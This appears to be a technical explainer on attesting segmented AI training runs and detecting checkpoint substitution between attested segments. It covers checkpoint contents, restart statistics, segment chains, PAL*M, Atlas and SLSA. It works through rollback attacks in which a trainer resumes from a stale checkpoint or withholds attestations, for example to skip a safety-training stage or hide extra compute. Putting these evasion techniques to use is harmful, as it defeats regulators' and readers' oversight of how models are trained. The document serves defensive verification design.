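# Off-record training and checkpoint substitution between attested segments of a training run

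## How a training run breaks into segments, and what an attestation says

Checkpoint substitution means replacing a model's saved state while training is paused, so that training resumes from a different state. Off-record training means training from a saved state without signed evidence of that training. Both matter when someone wants proof of how a developer made a model, such as a government that has agreed with another government to limit AI development, or a reader of a research paper who suspects that the test questions were in the training data. In one family of proposals, the training machines, or software on them, sign statements about their work. But large training runs stop and restart many times, and a machine can only sign for what it did while it was running. The evidence is therefore in separate pieces, and whoever checks it has to use how they fit together to work out what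 happened to the model in between.

### What a checkpoint holds

A language model learns in steps. At each step the machines read a batch of text, compute corrections to the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) that would help it predict that text better, and adjust the weights slightly. The optimiser, the rule that turns corrections into changes of the weights, keeps running averages of past corrections. These averages take up about twice as much space as the model itself, according to Alauda's *Checkpointing and Resuming TrainJobs*, the documentation of a commercial training platform. The next step depends on the weights, these averages, the position in the data, the state of the random-number generator and the schedule that sets the size of each adjustment. Together these make up the training state, which is everything the machines need to continue the run exactly.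 A checkpoint is a saved copy of all or part of the training state.

Partial copies are common enough to matter. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing*, the manual for one of its training libraries, lists a checkpoint's contents as the weights, the optimiser state, the step count, the number of samples consumed, the schedule, the data position and the run's configuration. But the user can switch off the optimiser state and the random-number state separately, both when saving and when loading. Hugging Face's *Trainer features*, which documents a widely used training tool, warns that if the optimiser files are missing, the optimiser restarts from scratch. The run continues, and the only visible sign may be a kink in the training-error curve. Comparing only the weights of two states would miss this kind of change.

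Checkpoints are also large. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the infrastructure company Lablup reports that a single checkpoint of a 102-billion-parameter model, trained on 60 machines, took up about 1.3 terabytes, with each machine writing its own part.

### Why runs stop

Hardware faults cause most interruptions to a training run. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs), or one every 2.8 hours, a count that later papers still cite. Of these, 47 were planned by operators or automated maintenance, for things like firmware upgrades and dataset changes. The other 419 were unplanned, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per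 day on another Meta job, which used about 32,000 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, that is roughly nine a day, compared with about eight unplanned interruptions a day for Llama 3 on half as many GPUs. Individual servers seem to have become more reliable, but larger clusters have kept the number of interruptions per day about the same. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs.

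Smaller runs also break, though less often. Lablup counted 23 abnormal terminations in 1,294 hours of training, about one every 56 hours. Restarts often fail too. A retry got training going again in only four of 12 automatic retry sequences, which totaled 73 attempts. One sequence failed 30 times in a row after a day of successful training. A complete record of such a run would contain many starts that never completed a training step.

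After each crash, the run must also repeat the work done since the last save, on average half the interval between saves. *CHECKMATE* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts this repeated work at 4,096 GPU-hours per failure for a run on 16,000 GPUs with a checkpoint every 30 minutes.

Another cause is preemption, in which the owner of the machines takes them back for a more urgent job, or a cloud provider reclaims spare capacity it had rented out cheaply. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing, cites a cluster of 64 such rented machines that had 127 failures in 24 hours.

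People also stop runs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports 9,582 manual restarts for changes to code or data in three months across the company's training jobs, 17.3% of all incidents. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 separate stretches in ten days. Two practices at ByteDance complicate any later check of the record. Engineers sometimes roll a run back several steps to confirm that new code reproduces the old error curve bit for bit, so an honest run may well resume from a state other than its latest. ByteDance's system also holds back some code changes until the next failure, so even an unplanned stop can separate two stretches of training that ran different code.

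The number of machines can also change at a stop. ByteDance adds machines in the stage that trains the model on long texts, and NVIDIA's library can load a checkpoint into a model that is divided differently across machines. Such a change alters what each machine holds in memory but not the saved files, so a comparison of states has to use the files or some other form that does not depend on the layout.

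Some failures no longer stop the run. Salpekar and colleagues train several copies of the model in parallel. When a server fails, only its copy drops out, and that copy later fetches the current state from machines that kept running. *PHOENIX* (2026) swaps the failed machine for a spare and repeats at most the interrupted step. These techniques will probably reduce the number of breaks caused by crashes in the largest runs, but they don't prevent planned stops. The replacement machine also still has to load a state from somewhere, which matters to anyone collecting evidence from each machine separately.

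### How a restarted run finds its state

The restarted program automatically loads the newest checkpoint in a directory. Kempner Institute's *Auto-resume* describes the logic for an open training framework. The program first follows a link named "latest", which the previous process updated after its last complete save. If the link is missing or broken, it takes the directory with the highest step number in its name. If there is no such directory, training starts from step 0. The function that chooses the checkpoint does not verify its contents. A damaged checkpoint will usually fail to load and abort the run, but an intact checkpoint that is the wrong one will load without an error.

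Other tools work similarly. Hugging Face's tool resumes from the latest checkpoint in the output directory, and NVIDIA's reads a small tracker file. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel* describes a more careful scheme, in which the program marks each directory as in progress while writing to it and skips marked directories when resuming. This protects against half-written files but not against a complete checkpoint that somebody else put there.

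A run can load the wrong state by accident. Alauda warns of a sorting mistake in which the program orders directory names alphabetically, places checkpoint 9 after checkpoint 100, and silently rewinds the run by 91 steps. Old checkpoints are usually still in storage. Kempner's framework keeps the last three by default, NeMo AutoModel keeps all of them, and Lablup's cluster store grew by some 510 terabytes in 55 days, mainly from checkpoints. Anyone who can write to the checkpoint directory controls which state the run resumes from.

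### Hashes, signatures and attestations

The standard remedy starts with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file of any size (256 bits in the common SHA-256). Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows how to find two different files with the same hash. If the checkpoint that one process loads has the same hash as the checkpoint that an earlier process saved, the two checkpoints are identical. A third party can confirm this without handling 1.3 terabytes of data, if it trusts whoever computed the two hashes.

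Because a large checkpoint consists of many parts, a Merkle tree is often more convenient than a single hash of the whole checkpoint. The program hashes each part, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. Changing any part changes the root. If a checkpoint has 1,024 parts, a verifier can confirm that one of them belongs under the root using that part and ten other hashes. When two roots differ, comparing the trees from the root down finds the parts that differ.

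A valid digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed exactly these bytes, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A signature does not expire by itself, so one made on the state at step 250 is still valid when the run has reached step 4,000. A signature alone therefore cannot establish freshness, which means that a state or statement is the current one and not an old valid one.

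"Attestation" has two established meanings, and *Software attestations*, part of the SLSA framework for software supply chains, asks readers not to confuse them. A software attestation is an authenticated statement about a piece of software, such as which source it came from. In remote attestation, a machine provides evidence about itself. In *RFC 9334*, an "attester" produces this evidence, a "verifier" appraises it, and a "relying party" uses the appraisal to decide whether to deal with the machine. Evidence about training needs both kinds of attestation, because a statement that certain weights came from certain code and data is of little use without evidence that the machine that computed them can be trusted. An attestation of training is therefore a signed statement of what code ran on what inputs and what outputs it produced. In this setting, the verifier both checks the evidence and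 decides whether to accept the model's claimed history.

The attestation usually comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected region of a processor that the rest of the machine, including its administrator, should be unable to read or alter. The hardware hashes the code that enters the region and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The verifier can send a random number that the signed reply must include, which prevents an old reply from being reused. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, name two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are using this approach to build records of model training. They count it among the fastest options to deploy, but it relies on the limited hardware security of current devices.

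The protection ends at the edge of the region, and checkpoints go to ordinary storage outside it. The hardware can correctly sign that a given program loaded a state with hash A, trained on data with hash B and saved a state with hash C, but this doesn't establish where the state with hash A came from. A segment is a stretch of training that ran without interruption and has its own attestation of this sort. A gap is the time between saving a checkpoint in one segment and loading it in the next. A developer can give the verifier a chain of segment attestations or a single statement about the whole run, but in either case the hardware can't attest to what happened in the gaps.

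### Two attackers

How useful a check is depends on who is substituting the checkpoint. In one case, the trainer is honest and somebody else controls the storage or the host machine, such as an intruder or an employee with more access than the job requires. People who write training software know this threat. Kempner Institute's *Source code for kempnerforge.checkpoint.manager* prints a warning when other users can write to the file that holds the training state, since any of them could plant code that runs when the file loads. The trainer can help the verifier against this attacker. The trainer knows which checkpoint was the latest, can keep a list of hashes where the attacker cannot reach it, and can have the resume program refuse any checkpoint that does not match. If the attacker also controls the host, they can tamper with the resume program, so the check must run inside protected hardware.

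In the other case, the trainer wants to deceive an outside verifier, perhaps to hide that the model trained on the test set. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a proposal for certifying training runs, is designed for this adversary. It assumes that the trainer controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage, and may collude with the program that assembles the proof, but cannot find two inputs with the same hash or forge a signature. The practical version also assumes that the trainer cannot imitate or extract the obfuscated program that does the signing. That is a strong assumption about software running on a computer the verifier does not control.

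A deceiving trainer has every old checkpoint, may have other machines that produce no attestations, and chooses which attestations to show. The trainer's private list of hashes offers no protection, because the trainer is the attacker, and a check in the resume program counts only if an attestation shows that this program ran. A trainer who possesses the hardware can also tamper with it. Petrie and Aarne point out that disturbing a chip's supply voltage at start-up can defeat the check on its firmware if the chip has no defence against this, and they want enclosures that at least reveal tampering. But neither attacker has to break a hash, a signature or a chip to exploit a gap between attested segments.

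### An example run

For example, a 4,000-step run might save a checkpoint every 250 steps. Segment 1 crashes at step 1,130. Segment 2 resumes from the last checkpoint, at step 1,000, repeats the 130 lost steps and continues to step 2,500, where the operators stop it as planned. Segment 3 runs from there to the end.

| Segment | Starts from the state at step | Stops at step | Last checkpoint | Steps executed |
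|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,130 (crash) | 1,000 | 1,130 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,500 (planned) | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 4,000 (end of run) | 4,000 | 1,500 |

The machines execute 4,130 steps to produce a model with 4,000 steps of training. The 130 lost steps are legitimate, but they leave nothing a verifier could examine, and a verifier who compares machine time with the length of the run will find a small surplus. A machine also signs nothing when it crashes, so suppose the signer issues a statement at every save. The last statement from segment 1 then covers the run up to step 1,000.

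The run has two gaps. The first opens when segment 1 saves its checkpoint at step 1,000, while that segment still has 130 steps to run, and closes when segment 2 loads a state. This gap might be short if retries are automatic, as on Lablup's cluster, where the median wait between attempts was 11 minutes. The second gap lasts from the save at step 2,500 until segment 3 starts. After a planned stop, that could be days. If nobody deletes any checkpoints, the directory holds four at the first crash and ten at the planned stop.

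In the honest run, segment 2 loads exactly what segment 1 saved at step 1,000, and segment 3 loads exactly what segment 2 saved at step 2,500. An attacker at either gap could instead supply an older checkpoint from the same run, a checkpoint from another run, or a state trained further off the record. A deceiving trainer could also present old attestations again.

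## What a segment chain and a run-level statement each commit to

A verifier can detect a change made to the state during a gap only if it has signed evidence of the state on both sides of the gap. A chain of segment attestations can provide this evidence, and so can some forms of run-level statement, though not the simplest.

### The fields of a segment attestation

No settled format exists for attesting one segment of a training run. Sun and Evans (2026), two Dell researchers, told a conference in October 2026 that AI models remain outside the established frameworks for recording where software came from. But published designs contain most of the necessary parts, and ten fields are enough to link the segments of a run.

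| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | Hash of a declaration that fixes the data, code, settings, initial state and number of steps |
| Segment number | 1, 2, 3 and so on |
| Previous attestation | Hash of the preceding segment's whole attestation, including its signature |
| Loaded state | Hash of the training state from which the segment started |
| Saved state | Hash of the training state at the checkpoint |
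| Step range | First and last training step between those two states |
| Data commitment | Hash that fixes which training data the segment read |
| Code measurement | Hash, computed by the hardware, of the training program and its environment |
| Nonce | Value that ties the attestation to one request |
| Signature | Signature over all the other fields, with a key that traces back to the hardware manufacturer |

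The declaration behind the run identifier has to exist before training starts, or the trainer could write it to fit the result. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for verifying small scientific training runs that works this way. A researcher explores freely, then posts a "blueprint" of the dataset, model architecture, settings and procedure to a tamper-evident ledger before each run that needs verification. The ledger also keeps the rejected attempts. A months-long run is harder to declare in full because engineers change the code along the way, as ByteDance's thousands of manual restarts show. The trainer would have to publish an amendment before starting any segment that uses new code.

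The two state hashes must cover the same parts of the training state. In SciCheck, the researcher divides a run into stretches of a fixed number of steps. The record of each stretch has the weights, the optimiser state and the state of the data augmentation (random changes to the training examples) at the start, but only the weights at the end. A verifier can therefore check that the weights carry over from one stretch to the next, but not that the optimiser state does. In a segment chain, both hashes should cover the full training state, in a form that doesn't depend on how many machines hold it.

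The timing of these hashes also matters. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. The same reasoning applies to every checkpoint, so the protected program should hash the state in its own memory before writing it to storage. When it resumes, it should hash the state it has loaded, since somebody could replace a file on disk between a check and the load. For models made of many files, CoSAI recommends a signed list with one hash per file, or per part of a very large file, and suggests using a single root hash to identify the whole model. A checkpoint that dozens of machines write in parts can use the same scheme.

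The data commitment is the hardest field to design, because a segment reads only part of the training data, in random order, from a disk outside the protected region. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, present a system for attesting operations on language models that handles the random order with a multiset hash. This is a hash that depends on which records the program read but not on the order in which it read them. The program turns each record $d_i$, joined to its position $i$ in the dataset, into a large number, and multiplies all these numbers together modulo a large prime $q$:

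$$\mathrm{MSH}(D) = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

It updates the product as it reads, so the dataset can stay on disk. The result matches the dataset's known value only if the program reads every record exactly once, and Chantasantitam and colleagues accordingly limit the method to operations on a full dataset. A segment is not such an operation. But if the three segments of the example run read separate parts $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$ that together make up the dataset, the products combine:

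$$\mathrm{MSH}(D) = \mathrm{MSH}(D_1)\cdot\mathrm{MSH}(D_2)\cdot\mathrm{MSH}(D_3) \bmod q$$

The verifier can check this total against the declared dataset. The total would be the same if the segments had swapped records, so the code and the random-number state must determine which records each segment reads. This is another reason to include the random-number state in the state hashes. For programs that read only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree over the records instead.

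### How the verifier checks a chain

The verifier starts with the declaration, a list of approved code measurements, the hardware manufacturer's public keys, the attestations $A_1$ to $A_k$ and the final weights. It then follows the steps below and rejects if any step fails.

1. Verify every signature, trace its key to trusted hardware, and find the code measurement in the approved list.
2. Confirm that all attestations have the declared run identifier, that the segment numbers go from 1 to $k$ without omissions or repeats, and that the nonces are the expected ones.
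3. Confirm that segment 1 loaded the declared initial state and began at step 1.
4. For each later segment, compare the hash of the loaded state with the saved-state hash in the preceding attestation. This is the state link.
5. For each later segment, hash the preceding attestation and compare the result with the previous-attestation field. This is the record link.
6. Confirm that each step range begins where the one before it ended, and that the last range ends at the declared number of steps.
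7. Check the data commitments against the declared data.
8. Hash the weights that the developer has presented and confirm that they belong to the last saved state.

The last check needs a Merkle tree because the saved state also contains the optimiser's averages and other things that a published model leaves out. If the weights have their own branch, the developer can prove that they belong to the saved state without revealing the rest. The whole procedure takes little work, since the verifier only reads $k$ short records and hashes one set of weights, without repeating any training.

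If every check passes, the verifier can justify accepting the model by following the chain from the start. Approved code turned the declared initial state into the state that segment 1 saved. Segment 2 loaded a state with the same hash, so it was the same state bit for bit, and the same reasoning applies to each later segment up to the final weights. The verifier doesn't learn where a checkpoint was during a gap or who copied it, but doesn't need to know. The argument assumes that the hardware is sound and that the approved code has no other way to take in data or weights while it runs.

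The two links are easy to confuse because both connect an attestation to the one before it, but they fail differently. Suppose the verifier checks only the record link. Segment 2 loads some state $X$ instead of the one from step 1,000, and its attestation contains the correct hash of $A_1$. All the signatures are valid and the records are in order, yet segment 2 continues a different model. Its attestation also contains the true hash of $X$, but the verifier doesn't compare that hash with anything.

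Suppose the verifier checks only the state link. Each segment continued from the state that the previous one saved, but attestations with the same start and end states are interchangeable. If the operators suspect a hardware fault, they might run segment 2 twice from step 1,000 and get identical results. This gives them two attestations with the same state hashes but different nonces, and perhaps from different machines. Either fits between segments 1 and 3, so the trainer can decide afterwards which one to show. With the record link, $A_3$ contains the hash of only one of them, and that one contains the hash of $A_1$, so the hash of the last attestation commits the trainer to every field of every attestation in the chain.

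The state link provides nearly all the evidence about whether somebody swapped the state in a gap. The record link matters more when the trainer may be choosing among genuine records. Even together, the two links don't rule out a fork, because two different segments can both load the state from step 1,000 and both contain the hash of $A_1$.

### Segments that crash

A system that signs only when an operation ends produces no signature if the process crashes first. PAL\*M works this way, and so does the framework that *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes for tracing a model from its data to its deployment. If each segment counted as one operation, segment 1 of the example run would have no attestation, and segment 2 would load an unattested state. An honest restart would then look the same as one with a substituted checkpoint.

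The example run avoids this with an attestation at every save. Some published designs also produce evidence during the run. In SciCheck, the researcher hashes the checkpoints of each epoch (one pass through the data) into a Merkle tree and posts the root to the ledger before continuing. An epoch is too long an interval for a large language model, which may see most of its data only once. Liu and Sharma's design signs a record after every update, with both a state link and a record link, but it counts an aborted run as rejected.

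In the simplest arrangement, each new attestation covers its segment from the start to the latest checkpoint and replaces the previous attestation. The example run then produces 16 attestations, one for each checkpoint, but the verifier needs only the last one from each segment. In the table, $S_n$ is the state after step $n$, $R$ is the declaration, $C$ is the training program and $h$ is the hash function.

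| Field | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $A_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | $h(R)$ | $h(R)$ | $h(R)$ |
| Segment number | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Previous attestation | none | $h(A_1)$ | $h(A_2)$ |
| Loaded state | $h(S_0)$ | $h(S_{1000})$ | $h(S_{2500})$ |
| Saved state | $h(S_{1000})$ | $h(S_{2500})$ | $h(S_{4000})$ |
| Step range | 1–1,000 | 1,001–2,500 | 2,501–4,000 |
| Data commitment | $\mathrm{MSH}(D_1)$ | $\mathrm{MSH}(D_2)$ | $\mathrm{MSH}(D_3)$ |
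| Code measurement | $h(C)$ | $h(C)$ | $h(C)$ |
| Nonce | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ |
| Signature | $\sigma_1$ | $\sigma_2$ | $\sigma_3$ |

The step ranges add up to 4,000. The 130 lost steps leave no gap in the chain because they were rerun in segment 2. The other 13 attestations still have valid signatures, so a trainer could attach a later segment to any of them.

Issuing attestations this way also changes which checkpoint an honest run can resume from. If segment 1 had finished writing its checkpoint at step 1,000 and then crashed before signing, the checkpoint would be intact but useless as evidence. The run would have to go back to step 750 and repeat 380 steps instead of 130. The automatic restart would need to find the newest checkpoint with a signed attestation, whereas current tools take the newest checkpoint whether or not it has one.

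The time needed to hash a checkpoint seems manageable if the machines share the work. Chantasantitam and colleagues found that hashing for a single query to a 15-gigabyte model with 8 billion parameters took 27 seconds, presumably nearly all of it spent on the model itself. Producing the signed evidence took about one second more. At that hashing speed, one machine would need around 40 minutes to hash a 1.3-terabyte checkpoint like Lablup's, while 60 machines that each hash their own part would need about 40 seconds. But the 60 machines would then have to contribute to one attestation, and existing systems do not yet have a way to do this.

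### How existing systems link their steps

The oldest of these systems, in-toto, comes from software supply chains. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its input files, called materials, and its output files, called products. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps and who may perform each one. A rule in the layout can require that the materials of one step match the products of an earlier one. This is a state link, and the layout's order of steps partly serves as a record link. In a training run, a saved checkpoint would be a product of one segment and a material of the next. The fit is awkward, though, because the owner lists the steps in advance, when nobody knows how often the run will crash.

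Atlas comes closest to a full segment chain. Its software hashes every input and output of each operation, which allows a state link. When an operation ends, the software also includes the hash of each verified input's earlier attestation in the new one, which is a record link. The attestations go into an append-only public log. A verifier checks the signatures, compares each file with its known good hash, examines the record of the operation and then follows the chain back as far as its own policy requires.

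Nobody can know the correct hash of a mid-run checkpoint beforehand, so it has to come from the previous segment's attestation, and the comparison is only as reliable as that attestation. The verifier's policy also matters, because a verifier who checks only one link of the chain will not see a break further back. Spoczynski and colleagues report that Atlas adds less than 8% to training time when fine-tuning (further training an existing model on a specific task) a BERT language model and a model that ranks search results. Chantasantitam and colleagues object that Atlas leaves the GPU outside its protected region, even though the GPU does almost all the computation in a large training run.

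PAL\*M includes the GPU. After an operation, its hardware produces one signature over the operation's name, the requester's challenge, and the hashes of the inputs and outputs. The signed evidence also identifies the software in the protected region and, if the operation used a GPU, the GPU's configuration. Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, to check the protocol for one such exchange against an attacker who controls the host machine. To cover several operations, a verifier matches the outputs of one attestation to the inputs of another. For example, matching a fine-tuning attestation to a query attestation shows that an answer came from a model trained on certain data. This gives a state link but no record link, because the signed data have no field for the hash of an earlier attestation.

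None of PAL\*M's defined operations quite describes a resumed segment. The inputs to a training attestation are the model's architecture, the dataset, the settings and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into units), but not a checkpoint. A fine-tuning attestation includes an existing model as an input, but not the optimiser state. If a developer attested segment 2 as fine-tuning, an attacker could replace the optimiser's averages in the gap without changing any hash that the verifier compares. Someone would have to define a new operation for resumed segments, which looks simple because PAL\*M lets users do so by adding a script that measures the operation's inputs and outputs.

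The measured overhead of attestation depends mostly on where the data are stored. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model of 124 million parameters, on a collection of books. With the whole dataset in protected memory, attestation added 0.014% to a training time of about 400 minutes. With memory-mapped data, which stay on disk until the program needs them, it added 5.61%. The difference comes from the multiset hash, which takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record regardless of how the program uses the record. The higher figure applies to large training sets, because they don't fit in protected memory. But a larger model does more computation per record, so the percentage should fall. When fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with memory-mapped data, the overhead was 1.4%. These figures compare PAL\*M with the same protected hardware without attestation, so they exclude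 the overhead of the protected hardware itself.

All of this was done on one machine with one GPU, and distributed training is still an open problem. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could attest its own share of the data and that a verifier could multiply the multiset hashes together. They leave the complexity of verification and the handling of corrupted machines to future work. Spoczynski and colleagues also leave distributed training to future work, and note that a verifier would have to check the messages between machines, among other things. A segment of a large run involves thousands of GPUs that exchange gradients at every step. One unattested machine could influence the weights on all the others, and the state hashes would still match at every gap between segments.

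### Three kinds of run-level statement

A run-level statement is one signed document that covers the run from its declared inputs to its final weights. It can include many or few details of what happened in between.

An endpoint statement contains only the declared inputs and the final weights. CoSAI calls this a provenance claim, in which an identified party attests that a certain process produced a certain model from certain inputs. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) gives a detailed example, whose training claims include the data, the code, the software environment, the settings, the type of hardware, the start and end times, a checksum of the training logs and the hash of the output. The claims have no field for a checkpoint or a restart. If somebody substitutes the state at step 2,500 of the example run, little in such a statement has to change except the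 hash of the final weights, and the verifier has no expected value for that hash. The logs might reveal the substitution, but only to a verifier who obtains them and has reason to trust them.

An itemised statement also lists the run's checkpoints or segments. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which adapts a standard for tracing the origin of images and video, similarly recommends that each checkpoint have its own record, with the previous checkpoint and the training dataset as its ingredients. The guidance also accepts a record of the final model alone if no intermediate checkpoints exist or if the developer won't release any of them. Most large runs would qualify for this exception, since they save checkpoints mainly to survive crashes. An itemised statement helps check for gaps only if it has two hashes for each restart, one of the state the earlier process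 saved and one of the state the later process loaded, because a single hash per checkpoint can't show a mismatch between them.

An observed statement comes from a control service that starts every training process, gives it its checkpoint and records each restart. It can contain the same hashes as an itemised statement, but its signer recorded the restarts itself, while the signer of an itemised statement may be repeating what the trainer supplied. The control service could also check a segment chain and sign the result.

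### Run-level statements in SLSA's format

SLSA's format for build provenance, the record of how a platform produced a piece of software, has fields for all three kinds. `subject` identifies the output, `buildType` the kind of process, and `externalParameters` the inputs under a user's control. `resolvedDependencies` lists the files the process fetched, `builder.id` identifies the platform the reader must trust, and `byproducts` holds other files the process generated.

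| SLSA 1.2 field | Endpoint statement | Itemised statement | Observed statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Hash of final weights | Hash of final weights | Hash of final weights |
| `buildType` | Training run | Training run | Training run |
| `externalParameters` | Settings, references to data and code | The same | The same, plus the instruction for resuming |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Hashes of data, code and initial state | The same, plus each loaded checkpoint | The same, as the service recorded them |
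| `builder.id` | Trainer's platform | Trainer's platform | Platform that includes the control service |
| `metadata` | Start and end of the run | Start and end of the run | The same, plus an added list of restarts |
| `byproducts` | Empty | Saved checkpoints or segment attestations | Saved checkpoints and restart log |

The mapping is inexact in places. `resolvedDependencies` is an unordered collection, so recording the order in which a run loaded its checkpoints requires an extra annotation. SLSA discourages listing every intermediate file under `byproducts` and recommends only those that are likely to be useful later and hard to reproduce, as the checkpoints of a large run are. The format has one start time and one end time, and no standard field for restarts. Users may add their own fields, but ignoring an added field shouldn't turn a rejection into an acceptance. A verifier who relies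 on a list of restarts should therefore reject any statement that lacks one, instead of assuming that the run never stopped.

The isolation rules in SLSA's strictest build level, Build L3, suit ordinary software better than training. The platform must provide a fresh environment for every build, and no build may influence the environment of a later one. If each segment counts as a separate build, a checkpoint carries influence from one build to the next. The rules allow this only if the later build specifically requests the checkpoint as an input.

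Treating checkpoints as a build cache, a store of intermediate results that later builds can share, doesn't work either. SLSA requires the output to be identical whether or not the build uses the cache. A training run would meet this condition only if restarting from step 0 produced exactly the same weights. ByteDance's engineers do reproduce a few steps bit for bit, but Nguyen and colleagues expect even an honest repetition of a short stretch to differ slightly because of floating-point rounding. Calling the whole run one build doesn't solve the problem, because a crash can destroy the environment, leaving the state only in storage outside it. To comply with the isolation rules, a run has to treat its own earlier output like any external file and declare it as an input with a hash.

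SLSA also does not cover producers who set out to deceive. Its levels describe how well a platform protects a well-intentioned producer's build, so a high level gives much more assurance against an intruder in the storage system than against a dishonest trainer who runs the platform.

Even with an honest trainer, the format can omit the hash of the checkpoint that training resumed from, which is the most important fact about a gap. At SLSA Build L3, the external parameters must be complete, but dependencies need only be listed on a best-effort basis. In SLSA's own example, the name of a code branch is a parameter and the exact version it pointed to is a dependency. By analogy, for an automatic restart, "resume from the latest checkpoint" would be a parameter and the checkpoint's hash would be a dependency. A statement could therefore omit the hash and still conform to SLSA, and the verifier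 would then be unable to tell which checkpoint the program had treated as the latest.

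## Resuming from an older checkpoint of the same run

A training run produces many genuine checkpoints, so an attacker can change the state in a gap by substituting an older checkpoint from the same run, without forging one. A checkpoint that is genuine but no longer the latest is called stale. Security researchers call replacing the current saved state with an older one a rollback attack, and they know it mainly from work on trusted execution environments.

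In the example run, segment 2 stops as planned at step 2,500, and segment 3 should continue from there. In a rollback attack, segment 3 loads the state from step 1,500 instead. That state has the correct hash, and segment 2 issued a valid attestation for it at the time, so a verifier who checks only whether a trusted machine once attested the loaded state will accept it. A verifier who checks the state link also compares the loaded state's hash with the final hash in the preceding attestation. If that attestation ends at step 2,500, the hashes differ and the verifier rejects the chain.

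Comparing step ranges may not reveal the swap. If operators can set the starting step by hand, they can record segment 3 as steps 2,501 to 4,000 even though it began from the state at step 1,500. The final model would then have had 3,000 steps of training instead of 4,000. The training program should therefore take the step number from the loaded state.

### What an attacker gains

Resuming from an older checkpoint doesn't change the final model by itself. If segment 3 loads the complete state from step 1,500 and runs the same code on the same data in the same order, it repeats the 1,000 discarded steps and ends with the same model as the honest run, apart from rounding differences. To gain anything, the attacker has to do something different after step 1,500 or benefit from running the same steps more than once.

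A developer might resume from an older checkpoint to undo a stage of training. Suppose the developer used steps 1,501 to 2,500 to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, or to make it forget a dataset that the developer had no right to use. If segment 3 starts from step 1,500 and continues with the later data, the final model never went through that stage. The attestation of segment 2 is still genuine evidence that the stage took place, and a regulator who sees it may assume that the released model went through that stage.

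A trainer can also run several continuations from one checkpoint, with different random seeds or data orders, and keep the one with the best test score. A reader of the resulting paper would assume that the chosen continuation was the only attempt. The discarded continuations also matter under an agreement that limits computation. Three full continuations from step 2,500 take 4,500 steps in total, but the record of the chosen one covers only 1,500.

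Similar problems have come up in protected machine learning. *Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga et al., 2020) describes a software company that wants to limit how many models a customer produces with its training program. The customer could get around the limit by restoring the file system to an earlier state and running the program again. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann et al., 2026) trains decision trees on sensitive records and adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. Each computation uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. An attacker who restores the state from before a computation gets that part of the budget back, and can average the noise away by collecting many results. In both cases, a check of one finished model would find nothing wrong, because each result looks legitimate on its own.

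### Visible and withheld attestations

Whether a segment chain reveals the attack depends on which attestations the verifier has. Let $A_2'$ be the attestation from step 1,500 of segment 2, and $A_2$ the one from step 2,500. $A_2'$ can be listed as segment 3's predecessor, and both the state link and the record link then hold. But if the verifier also has $A_2$, the chain has a fork, with one version of steps 1,501 to 2,500 in segment 2 and another in segment 3. The fork shows how far the run went back and that 1,000 attested steps are missing from the final model's history, but not why.

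If the trainer withholds $A_2$, the verifier receives this chain:

| Field | $A_1$ | $A_2'$ | $A_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous attestation | none | $h(A_1)$ | $h(A_2')$ |
| Loaded state | $h(S_0)$ | $h(S_{1000})$ | $h(S_{1500})$ |
| Saved state | $h(S_{1000})$ | $h(S_{1500})$ | $h(S_{4000})$ |
| Step range | 1–1,000 | 1,001–1,500 | 1,501–4,000 |

The hashes match, the records are in order and the step ranges add up to 4,000. An honest run in which segment 2 crashed shortly after step 1,500 would produce the same chain. Adding more fields to the attestations wouldn't help, because everything in this chain is true. Approved code did turn the initial state into the final weights through the recorded states.

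The shortened chain is therefore still good evidence of how the final model came about. A verifier can use it to check whether the test questions were in the model's training data, but not to find out how much training took place or how many continuations the trainer tried. A chain that skips a safety stage will pass unless the declaration made before the run includes that stage's data, in which case the chain's data commitments won't add up to the declared data and the verifier will reject it.

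Records outside the chain, held by someone other than the trainer, can expose the missing attestation by showing that the run went past step 1,500. The machines executed 5,130 steps for a 4,000-step model, a surplus of 1,130 steps compared with 130 in the honest run. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, two ordinary crashes would waste fewer than 500 steps in total, so a verifier who meters the machines has good reason to question the surplus. The verifier would also notice the omission if it had sent a new nonce for each save, or if the trainer had to post every attestation to a public append-only log.

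### Why a restarted program cannot tell

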